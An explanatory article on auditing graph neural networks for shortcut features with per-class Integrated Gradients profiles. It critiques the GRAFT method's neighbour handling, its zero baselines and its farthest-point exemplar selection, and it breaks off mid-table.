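# Detecting shortcut features in graph neural networks through per-class attribution

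## Graph neural networks, shortcut features and explanations of a whole class

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a network, such as papers that cite one another or products that people buy together. It predicts something about each item from the item's own attributes and those of the items linked to it. A GNN can score well on a test set by relying on an input that is unrelated to the task, which researchers call a shortcut feature. For example, if the papers on one topic in a collection happen to come mostly from one author, the model will learn to use the author's name to predict the topic, even though the name has nothing to do with what the papers are about. Per-class attribution is one way to look for such features. A program ranks every input feature by its influence on the model's output for a class, and a person then checks the top of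 the ranking for features that look out of place. Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, built such a method for GNNs and proposed it as a tool for auditing them.

### Node classification

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of them. A standard small example is Cora, a citation network whose nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers and whose edges are citations. Each paper has 1,433 node features, each recording whether a particular word from a fixed vocabulary occurs in the paper. Each paper also has one of seven class labels: Theory, Reinforcement Learning, Genetic Algorithms, Neural Networks, Probabilistic Methods, Case Based and Rule Learning.

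Node classification means predicting the labels of some nodes from the labels of others in the same graph. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) gives the model every paper's words and every citation (ignoring who cited whom), but only 20 labels per class, for a total of 140 labelled papers, or about 5% of the dataset. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions on 1,000 other papers. Because there are ten times as many words as labelled papers, some words will correlate with a class by chance. The model could learn these words as shortcuts, since the training data doesn't show which correlations are accidental.

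### One round of message passing

GNNs combine words and citations through message passing. In the general form that Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, give, each node collects information from its neighbours, transforms and aggregates it, and updates its own representation. A representation is a list of numbers, and at the start it is simply the node's features. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) performs one such round for all nodes at once:

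$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, holding the representations after $l$ rounds, and $H^{(0)}$ is the table of input features. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and a 1 wherever the diagonal links a node to itself, so that each node keeps some of its own information. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of links each node has, including the self-link, and dividing by the square roots of these numbers stops nodes with many links from dominating. The network learns the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ in training and applies the same weights to every node. The function $\sigma$ is non-linear and usually replaces negative numbers with zero.

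Under this formula, a word can affect a paper's classification more strongly through the paper's neighbours than through the paper itself. For example, if paper A is linked to papers B and C and there are no other links, then counting self-links, A has three links, and B and C have two each. In A's new row, A's own features get the weight 1/3, and those of B and C get $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41, each. If the word "reward" occurs only in B and C, A's entry for it goes from 0 to about 0.82 before the multiplication by $W$. If the word occurs only in A, the entry is about 0.33.

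Kipf and Welling's model for Cora runs two such rounds. The second produces seven raw scores per paper, called logits, one for each class. A final step called softmax turns them into probabilities. After one round, a paper's representation depends on the words of its immediate neighbours, and after two it depends on every paper within two citation steps. The average paper in Cora has about four neighbours, so the model usually uses far more text than the paper's own to classify it.

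The extra text makes the model much more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.559 for an ordinary two-layer network without the graph and 0.798 for a two-layer GCN. But the extra text also makes predictions harder to explain. If the model puts a paper in Reinforcement Learning, an explanation must either credit only the words in that paper or spread the credit over the papers around it.

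Three other architectures are common in work on explaining GNNs. The simplest version of GraphSAGE averages the neighbours' representations and keeps the node's own representation alongside the average. The graph attention network (GAT) uses the current representations to compute each neighbour's weight, whereas GCN fixes the weights by counting links. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the neighbours' representations without normalising and passes the sum through a small neural network. Sahoo and Mishra trained all four architectures, with two layers each.

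### Benchmarks and heterophily

Averaging over neighbours works best when neighbours are alike. Homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar, is usually measured by the homophily ratio, the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same label. This ratio is 0.81 for Cora. In a heterophilic graph, linked nodes mostly belong to different classes, so averaging mixes in words from nodes in other classes. The thirteen benchmark datasets that Sahoo and Mishra used include both kinds of graph.

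| Dataset | A node is | Nodes | Features | Classes | Homophily ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | a paper | 2,708 | 1,433 | 7 | 0.81 |
| CiteSeer | a paper | 3,327 | 3,703 | 6 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | a paper on diabetes | 19,717 | 500 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Coauthor-CS | an author | 18,333 | 6,805 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Coauthor-Physics | an author | 34,493 | 8,415 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Computers | an Amazon product | 13,752 | 767 | 10 | 0.78 |
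| Photo | an Amazon product | 7,650 | 745 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Actor | an actor | 7,600 | 931 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Chameleon | a Wikipedia article | 2,277 | 2,325 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Squirrel | a Wikipedia article | 5,201 | 2,089 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Wisconsin | a university web page | 251 | 1,703 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Cornell | a university web page | 183 | 1,703 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Texas | a university web page | 183 | 1,703 | 5 | 0.11 |

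The ratio is a crude statistic. Navuluru and colleagues caution that it depends on the number of classes and their balance, which makes raw comparisons between datasets unreliable, and that one graph can contain both kinds of neighbourhood. For example, links drawn at random between five classes of equal size would give a ratio of 0.20, so Squirrel's 0.22 may only mean that its links have little to do with class, not that unlike nodes attract each other. Accuracy tends to fall as homophily falls, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that standard GNNs seem to perform well on some heterophilic graphs, and that the harm depends on finer details of how labels and links relate.

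### What makes a feature a shortcut

The best-known definition of a shortcut feature comes from work on images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a feature that helps on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Its standard example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow stands on a beach. The definition works well when a second dataset is available, such as pictures of cows on beaches, but someone auditing a trained model often has none. It would also miss a meaningless feature that happened to stay predictive in the second dataset.

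For an audit, it is more useful to split the definition in two. A feature is a shortcut if the model relies on it and it has no meaningful connection to what the label stands for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) treat these conditions separately in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They leave it to domain experts to judge whether a feature is meaningful. For example, a hospital tag in the corner of a hand X-ray has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, so it is a spurious signal if it predicts age in the training data. They then measure whether a given model uses the tag, which requires no medical judgement. They take images without the tag that the model does not assign to the tag's class, add the tag, and count how often the prediction switches to that class. They call the model spurious if the rate is above 85% and normal if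 it is below 10%. These cut-offs are conventions, since reliance comes in degrees.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the labels are meant to record, as well as on how the model uses it. Suppose a model scores papers for the class Neural Networks by adding 2 points if the word "backpropagation" occurs and 3 points if "toronto" occurs, because every paper from Toronto in the training data is about neural networks. Deleting "toronto" from a paper lowers its score by 3. Anyone with access to the model can check this, whether or not they consider the word a shortcut. Now suppose the labels had recorded which university a paper came from, but had been applied to exactly the same papers. Training would have produced the same weights, but "toronto" would be the best evidence a model could use and "backpropagation" would be the shortcut.

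So the verdict changed even though the model, its data and every number computable from them stayed the same. No attribution method, however accurate, can supply the second part of the definition. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons by their position in the frame. People expect it to use shape, but the training data fit either rule, and which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

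A shortcut in a graph can be a pattern of edges, such as a ring, rather than a node feature. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, describe models that should recognise mutagenic molecules by functional groups such as nitrogen dioxide. Most mutagenic molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings, and the models learn to use the rings. A ranking of node features does not include these rings.

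### Local and global, features and structure

Explanations of GNNs can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the model assigned a particular paper to the class Theory. A global explanation describes the conditions under which the model assigns any node to a class. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the two by their inputs. A local explainer takes the model, one graph and the model's output for that graph, while a global explainer takes the model and the whole dataset.

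Feature-level explanations score node features, such as words, while structural explanations pick out nodes, edges or subgraphs. Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, explained each node with both an informative subgraph and a ranking of node features. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, evaluate the two types separately, with one set of metrics for feature scores and another for edge scores.

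| | Features | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Integrated Gradients on one node; GraphLIME; GNNExplainer's feature masks | GNNExplainer's edge masks; PGExplainer; SubgraphX; CF-GNNExplainer |
| **Global** | GRAFT | XGNN; GNNInterpreter; GNNXEMPLAR (in part) |

The local row contains many more methods than the other. Gradient-based methods measure how the output changes as the inputs change. One of them, Integrated Gradients, sums the model's gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. Perturbation methods hide parts of the input and measure how the prediction changes. GNNExplainer, for instance, learns a mask that keeps only the edges and features the prediction depends on. Surrogate methods such as GraphLIME fit a simpler model around one node, and counterfactual methods such as CF-GNNExplainer search for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the prediction.

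Global methods came later. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists only one, XGNN, which generates small graphs that maximize the model's score for a class. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) instead learns a distribution over such graphs. This approach works well for molecules, where the same small patterns recur, but poorly for citation networks, because the exact same subgraph with the same node attributes rarely occurs twice in a large graph, as Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) observe in *GNNXEMPLAR*. Their own method describes each class by rules about representative nodes. These rules can include conditions on node features, so Sahoo and Mishra's label for the method, "structural", is only partly right.

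Sahoo and Mishra present GRAFT as the first post-hoc method, meaning one that explains a model after training, to give global explanations at the level of features. Their claim leaves out models whose design makes each feature's contribution readable, such as additive graph models. It still needs qualifying, because Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, had already computed Integrated Gradients for every node of a trained GNN and averaged them, over all nodes or over groups of nodes, to get one score per feature. They worked on plant-pollinator networks, and the output they explained was how densely connected the network is, not a class. Sahoo and Mishra can fairly claim that the class profile, which ranks features for each class of a node classifier, and its use in looking for shortcuts are new.

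### GRAFT and the audit it proposes

GRAFT appeared in May 2026 and has four stages. The first, diversity-guided exemplar selection, picks ten nodes per class that lie far apart in the model's internal representation, so that they cover the class's variety. The second applies Integrated Gradients to each exemplar to score every feature. The third, class-level aggregation, averages the absolute values of these scores over the exemplars and ranks the features by the result to produce the class profile. In the fourth, natural language rules, a large language model writes a short description of the class from the top 15 features. The quantitative tests use the profile, not the description.

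An auditor runs GRAFT on a trained model, reads the top features for each class, and flags any that have no clear semantic relationship to the class label. In Sahoo and Mishra's profile of the Reinforcement Learning class in Cora, the top three words are "reward", "policy" and "agent", which are all clearly related to the class. A surname in fourth place would be flagged. The ranking is meant to show what the model relies on, which is the first part of the definition of a shortcut, and the auditor judges whether those features relate to the label. The audit can miss a shortcut that ranks too low for anyone to look at, or one that seems relevant to the class, as "toronto" might to a reader who knows how much neural network research has come from there.

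## Measuring how much each feature contributes to one prediction

GRAFT builds a class profile from explanations of single predictions, so any error in those explanations carries over into the profile. Each explanation covers one node and one class, and gives every feature an attribution, a number representing how much the feature contributed to the model's logit for that class.

In a linear model, each feature contributes its coefficient times its value. Under the earlier scoring rule for Neural Networks, "backpropagation" contributes 2 and "toronto" contributes 3 to the score of a paper that contains both. A GNN has no fixed coefficients, because its non-linear steps make the effect of one word depend on the others. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest stay the same. The method called gradient times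 input multiplies this gradient by the feature's value. It is exact for a linear model and needs only one backward pass through the network.

### Why the gradient at the input can miss a feature

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable function on which the gradient fails:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Here ReLU(t) equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. But x is the only input, and raising it from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1, so x should get an attribution of 1.

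Gradients and single deletions can both miss a word's contribution when another word has the same effect. Suppose part of a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where a is 1 if a paper contains the word "reward" and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for a surname that happens to go with the same class. In a paper that contains both, a + b is 2, so the output is 1 and both gradients are 0. Deleting just one of the words leaves the output at 1, so an auditor who tried deletions one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither word matters. This can easily happen with shortcuts, because they go with the class in the training data and so tend to occur alongside words that really belong to it.

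### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, measures the gradient at many points on the way to the input. The user first picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information. For word features this is usually all zeros, a paper with no words in it. A straight line then leads from the baseline to the real input $x$. The point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, so with a zero baseline, $\alpha = 0.5$ is a version of the paper in which every word is half present. At each point the program computes the gradient of the output $F$ for feature $i$. It averages these gradients over the whole line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

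$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the line from 0 to 2 is x = 2α. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In the two-word example, the same calculation gives 1/2 to "reward" and 1/2 to the surname.

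In both examples the attributions add up to the change in the output. This property is called completeness, and it holds in general:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

The first step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, the second uses the chain rule, and the third swaps the sum and the integral. The derivation also holds for networks that are not smooth everywhere, such as those with ReLUs, provided the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere.

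A program approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With 5 evenly spaced steps, the one-variable example gives 0.8 instead of 1, and with 25 it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the actual change in the output and to add steps if the two do not match. Sahoo and Mishra use 50 steps for each exemplar and do not report this comparison.

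Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For example, suppose the output is min(a, 3b) and both words occur in a paper, so that a = b = 1 and the output is 1. Along the line from zero, a is always the smaller of the two terms, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole 1 to a and nothing to b, even though deleting b would reduce the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues state the method's sensitivity property only for an input and a baseline that differ in a single feature, so Sahoo and Mishra overstate it when they summarise it as a guarantee that features affecting the output get non-zero attributions.

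If the network's output does not depend on a feature, Integrated Gradients gives that feature exactly zero. A word that is common in a class but ignored by the model therefore gets zero, whereas a simple count of words per class would rank it highly. This makes a clearly non-zero attribution good evidence that the model uses the feature. A zero is only weak evidence that the model ignores it, because a feature the model uses can also get zero.

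The method's inventors had already found something like a shortcut when they applied it to a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question asks for, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. By reading the attributions for individual questions, they saw that the classifier treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

GRAFT explains the logit, while the original paper defines the method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Using the logit helps because a probability close to 1 hardly changes when the features do. But a feature that adds 3 to the logit of every class gets an attribution of 3 for each class, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A high attribution therefore means that the feature changed the class's score, but not necessarily that it helped the model choose between classes.

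### Whose features to count in a graph

Applying Integrated Gradients to a GNN requires choosing which nodes' features to move from the baseline to their real values, and this choice can determine whether a shortcut shows up in the attributions.

For example, a model might average a node's features with those of its only neighbour, then multiply "reward" by 2 and a suspected shortcut z by 4. The node contains "reward" but not z, so its features are (1, 0). The neighbour contains both, so its features are (1, 1). The average is (1, 0.5) and the logit is 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4. Half of the logit comes from z, entirely through the neighbour.

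If only the node's own features start from zero, the neighbour's words stay in place, so the logit starts at 3 and rises to 4. "Reward" gets the difference of 1, and z gets nothing because its value on the node is 0 at both ends of the path. If the features of both nodes start from zero, the logit rises from 0 to 4 and z gets its full contribution of 2.

| Features that move along the path | "reward" on the node | z on the node | "reward" on the neighbour | z on the neighbour | Total |
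|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The node's own | 1 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| Both nodes' | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Completeness holds in both rows, since 4 − 3 = 1 and 4 − 0 = 4. Checking that the attributions add up would therefore not reveal that z is missing.

GRAFT's formula for an exemplar $e$ and a class $c$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_e[i] = x_e[i]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\alpha\, x_e, G)}{\partial x[i]}\,d\alpha$$

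where $x_e$ holds the exemplar's own features and $G$ is the graph, including the features of all its nodes. Only $x_e$ is multiplied by $\alpha$. Taken literally, this is the calculation in the first row of the table, and it would give z nothing.

Sahoo and Mishra claim that the method still reflects features that contribute through "higher-order neighborhood effects". This is partly true even of the formula as written. In a two-layer model, the first round of message passing sends a node's words to its neighbours and the second sends them back, and the gradient includes this path. But words that occur only on the neighbours still get no credit. One of the paper's proofs suggests a different calculation, because its example is a one-layer GCN that multiplies the normalised table of links by the feature table, which requires the features of every node rather than just one node's.

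*Explainable Multilayer Graph Neural Network for Cancer Gene Prediction* (2023) takes a middle course by computing an attribution for every feature of every node and then keeping only the row for the node being explained. In the example, this again gives z an attribution of 0.

GRAFT uses Captum, a general library of attribution methods that can be applied in more than one way. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum* shows how a widely used GNN library connects to Captum. For node attributions, this code passes in the whole feature table and returns one value for each feature of each node. If Sahoo and Mishra used it, they still had to turn the table of values into one list of features, either by adding up the rows, which recovers z, or by keeping only the exemplar's row, which loses it. They could also have written their own connection to Captum. Their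 paper doesn't say where to find its code, so readers can't tell which calculation produced the results.

Most of the weight behind a node's logit can come from the words of other nodes. In a two-layer GCN without the non-linear step, where every node has four neighbours (about the average in Cora), each link, including self-links, has a weight of 1/5. A node's own words can reach its logit by five routes, either staying at the node in both layers or going out to one of the four neighbours and back. Each route has a weight of 1/25, so the node's own words account for one fifth of the total weight and the words of other nodes for four fifths. The node's own share can be larger in GraphSAGE, which keeps the node's own representation separate.

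Leaving out the neighbours may not harm the ranking much in a homophilic graph, because most neighbours belong to the same class and contain the same words as the exemplars. The risk is greater in a heterophilic graph, where the best clue to a node's class may be a word that occurs on its neighbours but seldom on the node itself. Sahoo and Mishra's main tests with planted shortcuts can't reveal this problem, because the artificial feature appears on about 95% of the target class's own nodes.

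In *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*, Xie and Lu (2019) observed early on that attribution methods designed for images treat each node as a separate input, and so credit only the central node's own features. Their alternative adds up contributions along all the routes by which a node's features reach the central node's logit. On Cora, accuracy fell faster when they deleted neighbours according to these contributions than when they deleted them at random. This is a weak test, but it does show that the scores carry information. They also argued that single features are too numerous and sparse to be a sensible unit, and summed over features to get one score per node. Looking for shortcut features would require summing over nodes instead, to get one score per feature.

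When a program does move every node's features, Integrated Gradients can find signals on neighbouring nodes. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, tested this through PyTorch Geometric's connection to Captum, on artificial graphs where they knew which nodes carried the signal. In one test, the label depended on a central node and, more strongly, on its neighbours. Integrated Gradients placed 93% of its absolute attribution on those nodes, versus 77% for the plain gradient. These graphs had ten nodes with one feature each, and the model classified whole graphs, so the test is far easier than ranking 1,433 words in Cora.

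After including the neighbours, we still have to decide how much credit to give the edges, because the 2 points from z need both the word on the neighbour and the edge that connects the two nodes. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a GCN layer couples the graph's structure with its features in this way. Integrated Gradients with fixed edges gives both points to z. *GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) writes the model's output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among its variable factors, so z and the edge would each get 1 point.

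Applying Integrated Gradients to the edges is also possible but difficult. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) warns that this method systematically underestimates information that travels over many edges. Holding the edges fixed is reasonable for ranking words, as long as the reader remembers that each word then gets all the credit for the information it sends through the graph.

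### What a zero baseline means

An attribution is always relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a model score close to zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of graph models, sets all node and edge features to zero, on the grounds that all its networks then predict that the target pattern is absent.

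Sahoo and Mishra also use zeros, because a zero in a word feature means the word is absent. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a neutral score. If GRAFT changes only the exemplar's own features, the baseline is a paper with no words whose neighbors still have theirs, and the model may already be confident about the paper's class. In the example with z, the baseline logit was 3 and the final logit was 4. Reporting the baseline logits for each class would show how often this happens.

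A zero baseline also hides evidence that consists of a missing word. The formula multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, which is 0 when the word is absent from the paper. Suppose a model's logit for Theory is 5 − 3 × "experiment", where "experiment" is 1 if the paper contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. A paper without the word scores 5 and a paper with it scores 2, so the model relies heavily on whether the word is there. But for a theory paper that never uses "experiment", the word's attribution is 0, and all 5 points are counted as part of the baseline score.

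A model can use the absence of a feature as a shortcut. If every class except Theory came from a source that prints a copyright line, the model could identify Theory by the lack of one. The word "copyright" would get zero attribution on exemplars without it, so it could be missing from Theory's profile. It might still appear in the profiles of the other classes, where the word is present and can raise the score, so an auditor should read all the profiles before concluding that one class is free of shortcuts.

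Using the average paper as the baseline gives absent words a contribution too. If 60% of papers contain "experiment", the average value for that word is 0.6. With a weight of −3, a theory paper without the word gets a contribution of (0 − 0.6) × (−3) = 1.8. GraphSVX, a method for GNNs that Anakok and colleagues describe, similarly sets the features it leaves out to their average. An average baseline compares a paper with other papers, instead of with a paper with no words, as a zero baseline does.

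For dense features, which have a non-zero value on nearly every node, zero often has no particular meaning. If a model multiplies a paper's year of publication by 0.01, a zero baseline gives the year 2015 an attribution of 20.15, probably enough to put it at the top of every class profile. Yet if all the papers date from 2010 to 2020, the year can change the logit by at most 0.1. With 2015 as the baseline, its attribution would never exceed 0.05 in size. The choice of baseline alone would therefore determine whether an auditor flags the year as a shortcut.

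Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that a zero baseline may work less well for continuous features that are rarely zero. They suggest that this may partly explain GRAFT's weaker results on the Amazon and Wikipedia graphs, but they did not test another baseline to check.

### Comparing Integrated Gradients with gradient times input

Sahoo and Mishra compared Integrated Gradients with gradient times input. They trained all four architectures on three datasets, built profiles with each method, and measured how accurate the model remained when it was given only the top 20 features for each class. They call this measure Fid−, and higher values are better.

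| Dataset and method | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Integrated Gradients | 0.775 | 0.634 | 0.884 | 0.718 |
| Cora, gradient times input | 0.756 | 0.548 | 0.773 | 0.405 |
| CiteSeer, Integrated Gradients | 0.627 | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.401 |
| CiteSeer, gradient times input | 0.533 | 0.364 | 0.468 | 0.237 |
| Wisconsin, Integrated Gradients | 0.272 | 0.200 | 0.578 | 0.200 |
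| Wisconsin, gradient times input | 0.272 | 0.200 | 0.436 | 0.200 |

Integrated Gradients scored higher in nine of the twelve cases and tied in the other three. The widest gap overall, 0.430, was for GAT on CiteSeer. Sahoo and Mishra name GIN as the architecture with the widest gap, but that is true only on Cora.

Each number comes from a single training run, and some of the differences are too small to be strong evidence on their own. For GAT on Cora, the gap is 0.086, while the standard deviation of GRAFT's score across five runs is 0.121. The large gaps on CiteSeer are harder to attribute to chance, and all nine differences are in the same direction.

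The ties on Wisconsin are weak evidence about the two methods. Sahoo and Mishra write that the profiles were identical for GCN and GAT, and explain this by the dataset's sparse features. Their table has a third tie, for GIN. The tied score is 0.200 for both GAT and GIN. The measure is averaged over five classes, so a model that assigned every page to the same class would also score 0.200. Two quite different profiles could therefore tie by reducing a model to that level.

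The size of the gap depends partly on the network's design. If a ReLU network has no biases (constant terms) and all its input features move together from zero, halving the input halves the output. The gradient is then constant along the line, and the two methods agree exactly. For a GCN, any difference must come from the biases or from neighbours' features that stay fixed while the exemplar's features change. GAT adds another source, because its attention weights change with the features. This fits the small gap for GCN on Cora and the large one for GAT on CiteSeer, though it doesn't predict every entry in the table.

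The extra accuracy requires more computing time. On Cora, GRAFT computes 3,500 gradients to explain 70 exemplars at 50 steps each, while gradient times input needs 70. Sahoo and Mishra report that the GRAFT computation takes about 28 seconds on one processor core, which is fast enough for an audit.

Integrated Gradients beats simpler gradient methods on only some kinds of signal. When Higgins and colleagues hid the whole signal in one node out of eight, the plain gradient ranked that node first every time, while Integrated Gradients did so in 70% of cases. Integrated Gradients did better when several nodes carried the signal together. On a connected group of five nodes, it placed 72% of its attribution on the right nodes, compared with 46% for the plain gradient.

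### Shapley values and feature masks

The best-known alternative to Integrated Gradients is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of sharing costs among participants. Computing it involves switching the features from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in some order, and recording how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For min(a, 3b) with both words present, whichever word is switched second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2.

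Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar function and call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". For an audit, the even split seems safer because it keeps words that are necessary for the output in the ranking. But a single order over Cora's vocabulary takes 1,433 runs of the model if words are handled one at a time, and there are far too many orders to run them all, so any practical version has to sample or approximate. The procedure also runs the model on many unrealistic inputs that contain only some of a paper's words, and we may learn little from the results about how the model handles real papers. Sahoo and Mishra note that GRAFT could use Shapley values instead of Integrated Gradients, but they did not try it.

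GNNExplainer's mask only has to keep enough of the input to preserve the prediction. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the node features it keeps as the ones most responsible for the prediction, but the mask values are not shares of the logit and need not add up to any particular total. The mask can also leave out redundant features. In the earlier example, where either "reward" or a surname was enough for the full output, a mask that kept only "reward" would preserve the prediction but omit the surname.

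Higgins and colleagues found a related weakness in GNNExplainer. On the group of five nodes, its highest-scoring node always belonged to the group, but only half of its total attribution fell within the group. They concluded that GNNExplainer is better at finding a part of the input that preserves the prediction than at recovering everything that contributed to it. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs the fuller list, which is a good reason for GRAFT to start from Integrated Gradients.

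## Combining single attributions into a profile for each class

Integrated Gradients explains one node at a time, and a class can contain thousands of nodes. Describing the whole class requires choosing which nodes to explain and how to merge their attributions into one ranking. Sahoo and Mishra warn that these choices tend to be ad hoc and strongly affect the result. GRAFT explains ten exemplar nodes per class, averages the absolute values of their attributions, and keeps the 20 features with the highest averages.

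### Choosing ten exemplars

GRAFT compares nodes by their embeddings, meaning their representations just before the network's final layer. Nodes that the model treats alike tend to have similar embeddings. Let $h_v$ be the embedding of node $v$, $V_c$ the set of nodes in class $c$, and $\bar{h}_c$ the average embedding of the class. Farthest-point selection then picks the exemplars $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ as follows:

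$$e_1 = \underset{v \in V_c}{\arg\min}\ \|h_v - \bar{h}_c\|, \qquad e_{j+1} = \underset{v \in V_c}{\arg\max}\ \min_{i \le j} \|h_v - h_{e_i}\|$$

The first exemplar is the node closest to the class average. The program then measures how far each node is from its nearest exemplar, adds the node with the largest distance, and repeats until it has ten exemplars.

For example, suppose a class has ten nodes and each embedding is a single number: 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 28. The average is 7, so the node at 7 comes first. The node at 28 is farthest from it and comes second. The node at 0 comes third, because it is 7 away from its nearest exemplar and no other node is more than 6 away.

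The method selected the outlier at 28 at the first opportunity, which is typical of it. Ding, Yu and Wang (2019), in *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction*, describe the same procedure as a classic way to place a fixed number of centres so that no point is far from one. They note that in noisy data the farthest point is very likely to be an outlier. They therefore draw at random from a group of the farthest points instead of always taking the farthest.

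The outliers of a class may be nodes that the GNN misclassifies. Sahoo and Mishra do not say whether $V_c$ contains the nodes labelled $c$ or those the model assigns to $c$. If it contains the labelled nodes, a Theory paper that the model misclassifies as Reinforcement Learning probably lies far from the other Theory papers, so it is likely to become an exemplar for Theory. Its attributions would then partly show why the model did not predict Theory. This would matter most on Squirrel, where even the GraphSAGE model classifies only 31.5% of nodes correctly.

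Sahoo and Mishra say they adapted their selection step from GNNXEMPLAR, but GNNXEMPLAR chooses its exemplars differently. Armgaan and colleagues list each training node's nearest neighbours among the nodes with the same predicted class, and count how many lists a candidate appears in. They then repeatedly add the candidate that covers the most nodes not yet covered. This greedy procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In the example, if each list has two entries, the node at 28 is on no other node's list, so it would add no coverage.

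Including outliers can help an audit. Suppose 5% of a class's papers come from one publisher, form a separate cluster, and get an attribution of 3 for the word "copyright", while the other papers get 0. The word's average attribution is 0.15 over the whole class, but 0.3 over the ten exemplars if one of them comes from the cluster. Farthest-point selection can therefore highlight a shortcut that affects only a small, unusual part of a class, though it also highlights harmless oddities.

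### From ten lists to one ranking

Let $E_c$ be the set of exemplars for class $c$. GRAFT scores the features by their mean absolute attribution:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{e \in E_c} |\mathrm{IG}_e|$$

The 20 features with the highest scores form the class profile. Sahoo and Mishra also define two variants. The confidence-weighted variant gives each exemplar a weight equal to $p_c(e)$, the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ for that exemplar:

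$$\mu_c^{\mathrm{cw}} = \frac{\sum_{e} p_c(e)\,|\mathrm{IG}_e|}{\sum_{e} p_c(e)}$$

The contrastive profile subtracts from each feature's score its highest score in any other class:

$$\delta_c[i] = \mu_c[i] - \max_{c' \neq c}\mu_{c'}[i]$$

The table shows a made-up example for the Reinforcement Learning class, with three exemplars and a vocabulary of three words. The model gives the class a probability of 0.3 for exemplar A and 0.9 for exemplars B and C.

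| Word | A | B | C | Mean absolute | Signed mean | Confidence-weighted | Highest score elsewhere | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reward" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
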